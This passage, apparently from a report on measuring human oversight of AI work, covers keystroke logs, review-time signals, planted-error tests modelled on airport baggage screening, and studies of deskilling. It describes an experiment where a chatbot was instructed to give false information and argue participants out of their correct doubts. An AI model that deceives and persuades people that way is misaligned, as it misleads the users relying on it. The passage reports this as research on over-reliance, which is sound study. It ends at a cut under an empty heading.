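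Finally, a language model estimates how many steps the AI saved, but the tests of its estimates mostly didn't check that number. Twenty of the developers rated hypothetical steps that the model had generated for their own recordings, and gave more than 60% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for being a reasonable alternative. In a separate test, the model's hypothetical records resembled real recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of other tasks. Both results suggest that the steps are realistic, but the score depends only on how many there are. The scores stayed much the same when the researchers used a different model or reworded some steps, though both models could be making the same mistake.

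One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. A developer accepted the AI's changes to make a page fit small screens. The model replaced this one step with nine, including running the tests, fixing any failures and saving the changes with a description, but accepting the changes did none of those things. If the developer did them later, they would count twice in m. If the developer never did them, the score would credit the AI with sparing the developer work that nobody had done.

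Recording every keystroke and taking screenshots is also intrusive, and it may change how people work. Even a full recording doesn't show whether someone is paying attention. Qiao and colleagues warn that people may leave a window open while looking elsewhere, or read without touching the mouse.

### Keystroke records in writing and programming courses

Teachers already use simpler records, mostly to find out whether students did their own work. Grammarly's Authorship tool colours each passage of an essay to show whether it was typed by the student, generated by AI or copied from a source, and can replay the writing from start to finish. Provena, a similar tool for programming, records keystrokes and marks code as typed, pasted, inserted by the editor or changed outside it.

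These tools are better at showing how text was entered than where it came from, and people often paste text for legitimate reasons. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills found that the tool marked her dictated text as copied from another source. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports mixed results from a later test. In *I never knew what Provena did*, Tran, Brown and Price (2026) mention an earlier programming tool that flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with code the teacher had given students to paste.

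The opposite mistake happens when a student retypes an AI's answer. Several of the 73 students surveyed by Tran and colleagues suggested this as a way to get around Provena, and some believed it only counted keystrokes, so hitting the space bar would be enough. But retyping leaves traces. In an earlier analysis of one project in the course, most of the students whose work instructors found highly suspicious had typed their code, but spent little active time on it and wrote it more or less from top to bottom. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites similar findings for essays. However, a student who knows the answer can also write quickly and in order, and one of the 73 worried that getting the code right on the first try would look like cheating. Tran and colleagues say that Provena doesn't flag code for being correct, though it does report how linear the typing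 was. Nobody had yet measured how accurately it detects cheating, and the instructors did not use it to accuse anyone.

Students can also use an AI that the record doesn't cover. *RECAP* (2026) combined chat logs with edit histories in a software course. It captured code from all 41 students but chats from only 29, because others used tools such as ChatGPT in a browser. Someone with only the chat logs might have concluded that the other 12 worked without AI. Combining records also helps people interpret them. In *Editrail* (Zhang, Jhou and colleagues, 2026), 12 programming instructors identified AI use more accurately and quickly when they saw the AI's contributions within each student's edit history than when they had only the code and chat logs.

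The time a person spends, which every log records, partly reflects the software. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of essay-writing with two chatbots, one typically took 18.3 seconds to reply and the other 4.1, so students with the slower one seemed to spend longer on each turn. The amount of editing may be a better sign of effort. In *Tracking Editorial Footprints* (2025), 15 students wrote with ChatGPT once quickly and once thoroughly. The texts were about equally long, but the students made significantly more edits and used a wider range of prompts when they were being thorough. However, they had been told to be thorough, and a student who knew that edits counted could easily make more of them.

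A few cases in *NIRVANA* show what such counts miss even when nobody is trying to mislead. One student got the ideas for an essay from ChatGPT but wrote every word alone, and so counted as an independent author. Another had ChatGPT write the first draft, adopted the draft's position and adjusted the wording to sound more personal. That student counted as a balanced collaborator. Two of the researchers, who teach writing, saw the difference when they replayed the writing sessions alongside the chats. Replaying every essay would take too long in most courses, but a teacher could use the numbers to choose a few, then ask those students how they arrived at their arguments.

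## Testing whether people check what the AI gives them

A record of the work may show that an analyst opened a source, but not whether she would have noticed that it contradicted the AI's claim. A supervisor can look for signs that usually accompany checking, such as the time she spends on a review, or plant a known mistake and see whether she catches it. The signs are easy to collect and cover all of her work, but the absence of any one of them can have an innocent explanation. Planted mistakes give a clearer answer, but using them safely takes care, and a supervisor needs many of them to learn much about one person.

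### Review time, overrides and requests for evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that someone overseeing an AI agent may have stopped paying attention. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. The reviewer may disagree with the agent less and less, or stop asking for information when the stakes rise. The table also gives an innocent explanation for each sign and a way to tell whether inattention or the innocent explanation is the cause.

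| Sign | Worrying reading | Innocent reading | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | She no longer reads closely | The AI makes fewer mistakes, or she has learned where they occur | Audit a sample of what she approved |
| Long or difficult items take no more time than easy ones | She skims everything | Automatic tests cover the difficult parts | Ask which parts she read herself |
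| Overrides become rarer | She accepts whatever she gets | The AI improved, or she gives it better instructions | Compare the AI's error rate before and after |
| She rarely opens sources or asks for evidence | She takes claims on trust | She knows the sources, or looks things up elsewhere | Ask her what one of the sources found |

Review time is most informative when it is too short for the person to have read the work. At 240 words a minute, an 8,000-word report takes about 33 minutes to read, so someone who approves it three minutes after it arrives hasn't read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence that they did read it, because they may not have been reading the whole time.

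Moderate changes are harder to interpret. In Lijo's model of checking, with the same costs as before, the best plan is to check for about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts contain a fault and about four minutes when 2% do. A reviewer who cuts her checking from 16 minutes to four may be responding correctly to a better AI, or she may wrongly believe that the AI has improved. Her review times are the same in both cases, but in the second, ten times as many faulty drafts go out.

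Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may react less sharply, but such a belief could affect them in a similar way.

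The override rate alone doesn't show how carefully people check the AI either. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes and never overrules it when it is right. She overrides it in 6% of cases. That rate would fall to 3% if the AI made half as many mistakes and she stayed as careful, or if the AI stayed the same and she caught half as many. A high rate doesn't prove that people are checking carefully, since most overrides in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment rejected correct advice.

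Requests for evidence are a more useful measure when compared with the stakes of each claim. An analyst who opens every source behind a drug dose and none behind the introduction probably checks better than one who opens a third of the sources in each. Clicks don't show that anyone read the page, though, and some people look only at the list of references. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

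All these signs become less reliable once people know that someone is counting them, since it is easy to click on links without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues mention this problem, known as Goodhart's law. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data in appraisals.

### What people did before they accepted planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked for signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers recruited 77 people at two universities, with an average age of 22, and had them do three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers had told the chatbot to give wrong information and defend it:

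- **Ranking.** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong order, which common sense could expose.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particles, which participants could find by reading the article.
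- **Trip.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot's suggestions contained 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, which a web search could expose.

For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final answer. For the ranking, it was based on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

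A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. Software cut the records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar stretches together, which produced 154 groups. The researchers kept the 54 whose link with over-reliance held up in data they had set aside. Of these, 18 went with significantly high or low over-reliance and 36 with neither. They described five patterns:

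| Behaviour | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Did so one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Starting (summary, trip) | No clear pattern | Scrolled through the task page and paused to read it |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Returned to its answer for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
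| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, then typed and deleted questions to the chatbot | No clear pattern |

The nine people who showed the last pattern seemed to be checking. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" and then accepted the wrong answer. One participant described arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". A supervisor who counted challenges to the AI would have rated these people as careful. Their doubts were justified, but they raised them with the chatbot that had made the mistake and had instructions to defend it. So it is better to count only checks against another source, such as the original article or a web search.

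The other patterns make sense but are weak evidence about any one person. Someone who pastes a paragraph with a false price has already done most of what the score counts as over-reliance, but the same pasting would have been harmless if the price had been right. The time limit may have rushed people, and the researchers acknowledge that motivation and subject knowledge could also produce these behaviours. Some patterns come from very few people, and the researchers say they have too little data to build a model to predict over-reliance.

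People may also behave differently from task to task. One participant quoted in the paper over-relied on the chatbot's ranking but showed low over-reliance on the summary, correcting the chatbot's text to match their own understanding of the article. A label such as "over-reliant user" would have fit this person on only one of the two tasks.

### How airports plant threats

Many airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. Their system, called threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it was a planted image.

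In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew about the monitoring. To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners detected real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. The odds of catching the real item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

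However, the scores overstated screeners' absolute detection rates. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the plants, so a screener who catches 90% of plants probably doesn't catch 90% of real threats. An analyst's score on planted references probably also overstates how many of the AI's own mistakes the analyst catches, unless the plants are as hard to spot as those mistakes.

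### Which mistakes to plant

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners found 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats planted among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those planted in bags. If screeners learn to look for such oddities, they can score well without getting better at finding threats.

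Planted errors in documents can also be too obvious. An AI's invented references usually have plausible titles and real journals, so a crude fake like "Smith, J., *A Study of Nurses*" would test very little. It is better to collect mistakes the AI has made, check that a colleague finds them realistic, and insert them in similar places. For the nursing report, these might include a reference that doesn't exist, a real one that doesn't support the claim, and a figure that differs from the hospital data. Someone could also delete an important caveat to see whether the analyst notices. For code, a useful planted error might be a monitor that reports success even when a backup has failed.

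Planted errors should cover every kind of mistake that matters, because people get better at finding the kinds they have been shown. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a T or an O, both of which were rare. In versions where all the extra planted screens contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary screens, but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared in most of the planted screens. By the same logic, if a company plants only fake references, its analysts may learn to catch those and still miss wrong figures.

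People score well when plants are easy or familiar. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years until it was hard to tell good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport guaranteed to replace only 10% of the images each year. The data couldn't show which. An organisation can get some idea of whether familiarity is raising scores by mixing in new plants. If people catch 95% of the old plants but only 60% of equally difficult new ones, the old ones are probably too familiar to measure how well people check.

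The test should also include correct items. An analyst who flags every reference will catch every fake, so her score means little without the share of genuine references she flagged. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate the equivalent share for the screeners, because the system didn't separate false alarms from bags rejected for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

### How often to plant them

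Airports typically plant test items in 1% to 4% of bags, and the airport Buser and colleagues studied planted them in 2.9%. At that rate, a report with forty references would contain about one planted reference.

The rate matters because people miss more of what they rarely see. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell a target from something else did not change reliably (g = 0.13). Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true shift may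 be somewhat smaller than the average.

These experiments used pictures, and checking text may be different. But if the same thing happens with text, an analyst who has found 200 genuine references in a row may see something odd in the next one and assume it is genuine anyway, and this would become more likely as the AI gets better.

Planted mistakes can counteract the effect by making mistakes less rare. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted mistakes raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback after each plant. However, between a sixth and a quarter of the screens in these experiments were plants. Few offices would tolerate a rate of 20%, and it isn't clear that 3% would help much.

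Frequent planted errors can also make people too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also caused more false alarms. Bursts can also overstate how well someone usually checks, because she may check better when mistakes are common. A low, steady rate of planted errors avoids this problem, as long as the planting continues after the test period ends.

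### Keeping plants out of real work, and telling people

A planted mistake that reaches a client or a patient is simply a mistake. At the airport, the system removes the plant as soon as the screener reports it, and the screener has to inspect the same bag again without it. An office could follow similar rules:

1. Insert plants only in a review copy, and keep the original untouched.
2. Record each plant in a list that the reviewer can't see but at least two other people can.
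3. Block the work from going out until someone has removed every plant on the list.
4. Have the reviewer look again at any passage that contained a plant, because it may also contain a real mistake.
5. Don't plant anything in urgent work or in systems that act immediately, such as a coding agent with access to live data. Use old cases or a separate test system instead.

The fourth rule addresses a danger that Buser and colleagues describe. Screeners who see only planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no plant, even if they have just spotted a real bomb. An analyst who flags a strange figure and learns that nobody planted it should therefore treat it as more urgent. Airports use covert tests partly to keep screeners expecting real threats.

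It is best to tell people beforehand that some mistakes will be planted, what kinds, and who will see the results, but not where the mistakes are. The airport's scores were informative even though the screeners knew about the system, so the test doesn't have to be secret to be useful. Employees who discover a hidden scheme may reasonably feel that their employer has been setting traps for them, and they may start to dismiss real mistakes as tests.

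People should learn about each planted error soon after they finish the review, and always before anyone uses the work. Otherwise they will blame the AI for the error. If 1% of an AI's references are fake and the company plants another 3%, the analyst will think the AI is four times as unreliable as it is, and may stop using it where it would help. But confirming every correct item too could backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people got feedback after every item, probably because it kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

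### How little a few tests show about one person

Suppose an analyst catches seven of ten planted mistakes. Her score is 70%, but with only ten tests, luck plays a large part. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with it.

| Caught | Score | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
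| 35 of 50 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

So ten tests can't show whether the analyst misses most mistakes or hardly any. They are also too few to compare people reliably. If two colleagues both catch 80% of mistakes in the long run, their scores on ten planted mistakes will differ by two or more about 39% of the time.

A pass mark would still misclassify people. If a company retrains everyone who catches fewer than seven of ten planted errors, it will retrain about 12% of people whose true catch rate is 80% and pass about 38% of those whose true rate is 60%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, and describe these misses as direct evidence of degraded judgement. That seems too strong for a single miss, which may only mean that the error was hard to spot. An unneeded break does little harm, so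 a few misses may be enough to justify one, but not to draw a conclusion about the person's ability.

The intervals also assume that each plant is a separate test. Ten fake references in one report aren't separate, because an analyst in a hurry that day may have skipped the whole list. The ten misses would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so spreading the plants over ten reports would be better.

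The airport data show how many tests it takes in practice. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences instead of chance. It took 125 plants per screener on average to reach 0.7, which is usually considered enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. To reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for someone, it took 214, and 0.9 took 481. Reliability grew with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r and someone makes it k times as long, then

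new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Doubling 125 plants to 250, for example, gives 2 × 0.7 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82. An analyst who met one plant a week would need more than four years to reach 214, and both she and the AI would have changed by then. Offices might need fewer plants if their staff differ more from one another than trained screeners do, but ten is unlikely to be enough in any office.

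A small scheme is more useful for judging a way of working than for judging individual analysts. If 20 analysts each get ten planted mistakes and together catch 140 of the 200, the result is compatible with a true catch rate of about 63% to 76%, or a somewhat wider range if the analysts differ a lot. The company can also see which kinds of mistake people miss. If they catch nearly all the fake references but few of the wrong figures, it could give everyone easier access to the hospital data without ranking anybody.

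Organisations that don't want to plant mistakes can have two people review the same AI draft separately. If a colleague finds 20 mistakes and the analyst found 14 of those, she caught roughly 70% of the mistakes, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The estimate will be too high if both tend to overlook the same difficult mistakes. The second review takes as long as the first, but every mistake the two reviewers find is real, so the report improves. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases in simulated breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

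## Testing what people understand and can do without the AI

An analyst could catch every planted mistake in the AI's drafts and still be unable to write a report without the AI. A supervisor can find out what she understands and can do alone by asking her about a report she has just finished, having her do similar work with the AI switched off, or testing her on new cases weeks later.

| Test | Example for the analyst | What a good result shows | What else could explain a poor one |
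|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about finished work | "Why did you choose this estimate of the shortage?" | She understands this report and can defend it | She has forgotten details that she could look up |
| Similar task with the AI withdrawn | Write a section of another report the same week | She can do this work now | She gave up early, or is rusty with the older tools |
| New cases later | Find the flaws in an unfamiliar report a month later | Her skill lasts and extends to new material | The new cases are harder |

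Asking people about their work is the quickest test, because ten minutes of conversation may be enough. Padmakumar and colleagues used this kind of test when they asked developers about their own programs. But good answers about a report written with AI don't prove that the person could have written it alone, or that they learned anything from it, since they may have known the answers for years.

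Testing people after withdrawing the AI comes closer to real work, but the result depends on their willingness to try as well as their ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After working with an AI, people did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. According to heise online's *Study*, the effect appeared after only about ten minutes of AI use, which is very unlikely to have damaged anyone's reading ability. Liu suggests that people had come to expect immediate answers. This fits a warning in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) that a drop right after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions. It is therefore worth giving people a warm-up task and recording whether they got an answer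 wrong or stopped trying.

### Lost skill and skill never gained

People can do badly without the AI because they have lost a skill or because they never learned it. *When AI performs, what remains?* calls the first deskilling and the second never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, points out that deskilling is easier to notice, because earlier assessments showed that the person was competent, whereas a trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier score to compare against.

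To tell the two apart, researchers need to test people before they get the AI and include a comparison group that never has it. The table gives invented scores for three groups of analysts, who all take both tests without the AI.

| Group | First test | A year later, after using AI | A year later, never had AI | What happened to the AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New graduates | 40% | 50% | 65% | They learned less than they would have |
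| Experienced analysts | 80% | 70% | 80% | They lost skill |
| Experienced analysts, harder second test | 80% | 70% | 70% | AI made no difference |

A company that tested only its AI users would conclude that the graduates were doing well and that both groups of experienced analysts had lost skill. It would be wrong about the third group and would overlook the 15 points that the graduates failed to gain.

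Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity to estimate:

skilling effect = average result of people who had the AI until now and have just lost it − average result of people who never had it.

In the table, this is −15 points for the graduates, −10 for the first experienced group and 0 for the second. To estimate it, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the AI throughout and others never to have it, while the rest start or stop at staggered dates. The common alternative of switching the AI on or off at random for each case doesn't work here, because a doctor who uses the AI for some patients may already treat the others differently. Of the 274 randomised trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

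The distinction also affects what to do about a poor score. An analyst who has lost a skill probably needs practice, while one who never learned it needs teaching, and it would be unfair to tell her that she had let it decline.

### Learning to program with an AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learned from a new task. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could produce the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. They had to find errors, explain what code did and answer questions about concepts.

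The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin suspect they learned from fixing them.

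Nobody in the experiment had used Trio before, so the AI group learned less about it rather than losing knowledge they already had. This could only be detected by comparing them with the comparison group. The quiz came minutes after the task, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would last. The quiz also contained no programming, so it measured understanding of Trio but not the ability to write a program with it.

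Quiz scores varied a lot with how people used the AI. The four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Two people had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

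Other experiments have found similar effects in people who are still learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who never had a GPT-4 tutor, those with unrestricted access to one scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version of the tutor that guided students largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

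The harm isn't universal, however. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (September 2026), people whose AI assistant gave them feedback on how they were using it did about as well on an unaided test as people who had worked without AI. The feedback may therefore have protected learning without adding to it.

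Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who chose not to are weaker evidence. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But the people who asked may have been slower to begin with. The study also found that scores achieved with the AI overstated what the same people could do alone, which is a safer conclusion.

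### Doctors before, during and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancerous. An AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looks back at 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth of this kind, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

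The observational study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Also, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

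A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill after doctors had used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

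| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the one in Poland is still possible.

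The study also had no group that never used AI. That may not matter much for the experienced doctors, whose skill one would expect to stay about the same. But the less experienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first and last phases, and might have improved more without the AI. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that time makes such results hard to interpret, though they cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after about 300 procedures.

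Both studies could be right. When the Polish doctors performed the later procedures without AI, they were still using it in others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, testers should measure unaided performance twice, right after the AI is withdrawn and again after some weeks without it. The first test shows how people would perform in a sudden outage, and the second shows whether their skill comes back with practice.

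Neither study is much use for judging an individual doctor. The largest fall among the experienced Norwegian doctors was from 36.1% of 216 procedures to 28.5% of 260, and even that could be due to chance.

### Judging the news and returning to manual writing

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested people right after they used AI and again weeks later. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

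The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. On new items right after the discussion, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. But at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points from the first session to the last, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). So at least part of the larger drop probably comes from tiredness or waiting for the chatbot's answer, not from a lasting loss of ability.

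Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without AI. People might have become bored and careless by the third session anyway, so the study is weak evidence that AI damaged a skill. It is better evidence that the conversations didn't teach one, because the interval includes at most a small improvement. But they designed the chatbot to persuade people, and one designed to teach might do better. Eighteen participants doubted the chatbot at first but later trusted it, and some said it had taught them to spot fakes. The group's scores show no such improvement, so asking people whether they have learned something can't replace testing them.

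An experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* (2026) did include people who never had the AI. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task from their line of work, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Some wrote by hand, some developed their own ideas with an AI, and some copied and pasted its answers. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

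Compared with writing manually, copying from the AI lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%, and lowered both their sense of meaning and their confidence in working without AI by nearly 10%. The declines in meaning and confidence persisted after the second task. People who had copied were also 21% less satisfied with what they then wrote manually. Collaborating with the AI had no comparable effect.

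All of these are feelings, and the results don't show that anyone wrote worse. The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't support the suggestion in the university's account that the decline is hard to reverse. But it gives a reason to measure confidence separately from skill, since an analyst who doubts herself may avoid unaided work that she could do well.

### Which losses matter

A lost skill matters if someone will need it to notice the AI's mistakes, to take over when the AI fails, or to learn something else they need. An analyst who can no longer format a list of references by hand has lost nothing important, but she can't supervise an AI that cites studies if she can't tell whether a study supports a claim. Shen and Tamkin applied this principle to their quiz by leaving out questions on writing code, because programmers can easily correct syntax mistakes with a search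 or an AI, and concentrating on what programmers need to judge the AI's code.

People can't always stay good at checking work if they lose the skill of doing it, though, because programmers, for example, may learn to find errors by making their own. Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that simulations or exercises could replace the lost practice, but that an organisation has to test whether they do.

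Gan and Gan also show why an organisation might let an important skill decline even if it plans ahead. In their model, staff and an automated checker both look for errors, and staff skill adds less when the checker is better. With the weakest checker in their example, the organisation finds 86.8% of errors, and its staff still find 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the best checker, the organisation finds 99.3% but no longer pays for routine practice, and its staff find only 21.5% when the checker fails. These numbers come from a model, not real staff, but they show why good results with the AI are weak evidence of how people would cope without it.

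A company can't rely on retraining people after a failure, because training takes time. Suppose it needs ten analysts' worth of checking skill, loses 10% of what it has each quarter, and new training takes four quarters to work. It will lose skill three times before the training takes effect in the fourth quarter, so it has to start with 10 ÷ 0.9³, or about 13.7 analysts' worth.

### A schedule for unaided tests

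Some industries already require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and must also pass an annual operating test. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying time did.

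A consultancy could manage with much less. The times below are guesses that it should replace with its own.

| When | Test | Analyst's time | Colleague's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the analyst gets the AI | Write one section and find the errors in another | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Once a month | Answer questions about a report she has just finished | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| In three quarters of the year | Check or write part of a report | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
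| In the remaining quarter | Repeat the first test with new material | 4 hours | 1 hour |

After the first test, this takes 13 hours of the analyst's year and 5.5 of her colleagues', for a total of 18.5 hours, or about 1% of an 1,800-hour working year. For 20 analysts, it comes to 370 hours, about a fifth of a full-time job. The company can save some of this time by using sections that a client needs anyway. If a section takes two hours by hand and half an hour with the AI, the test adds only an hour and a half. It makes sense to test only the skills that matter, and to stop testing a skill once nobody will need it.

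These few hours of testing can show that a skill is fading, but they probably don't provide enough practice to preserve it. If scores fall, the company should add regular unaided work and check whether the scores recover.

Analysts should have the data and reference works they would have in a real outage, but no AI, and someone has to check that they don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An office could instead hold the test in a supervised room, which is less intrusive than recording screens.

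The company can create a temporary comparison group by randomly choosing half of its new analysts to get the AI in January, giving it to the rest in July, and testing everyone in June. The analysts who wait will work more slowly for six months, which may cost far more than the tests. Many of them will have used AI at university, so the comparison shows only the effect of using it in this job. With ten people in each group, the company would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Shen and Tamkin found a difference of 0.74. A small company would do better to pool its results with other companies, or to rely on published experiments for how AI affects skill and use its own tests to check whether its staff can still do the work.

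## Giving people feedback after the work

After a bank measures how a loan officer uses the AI, it has to decide what to tell her. It could give her a score, compare her with her colleagues, or show her the cases she got wrong. It could also tell her how accurate the AI is, how accurate she is, or whether she followed the AI when it was right. The same record can lead to opposite advice depending on what the bank chooses to tell her.

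### Three messages for one loan officer

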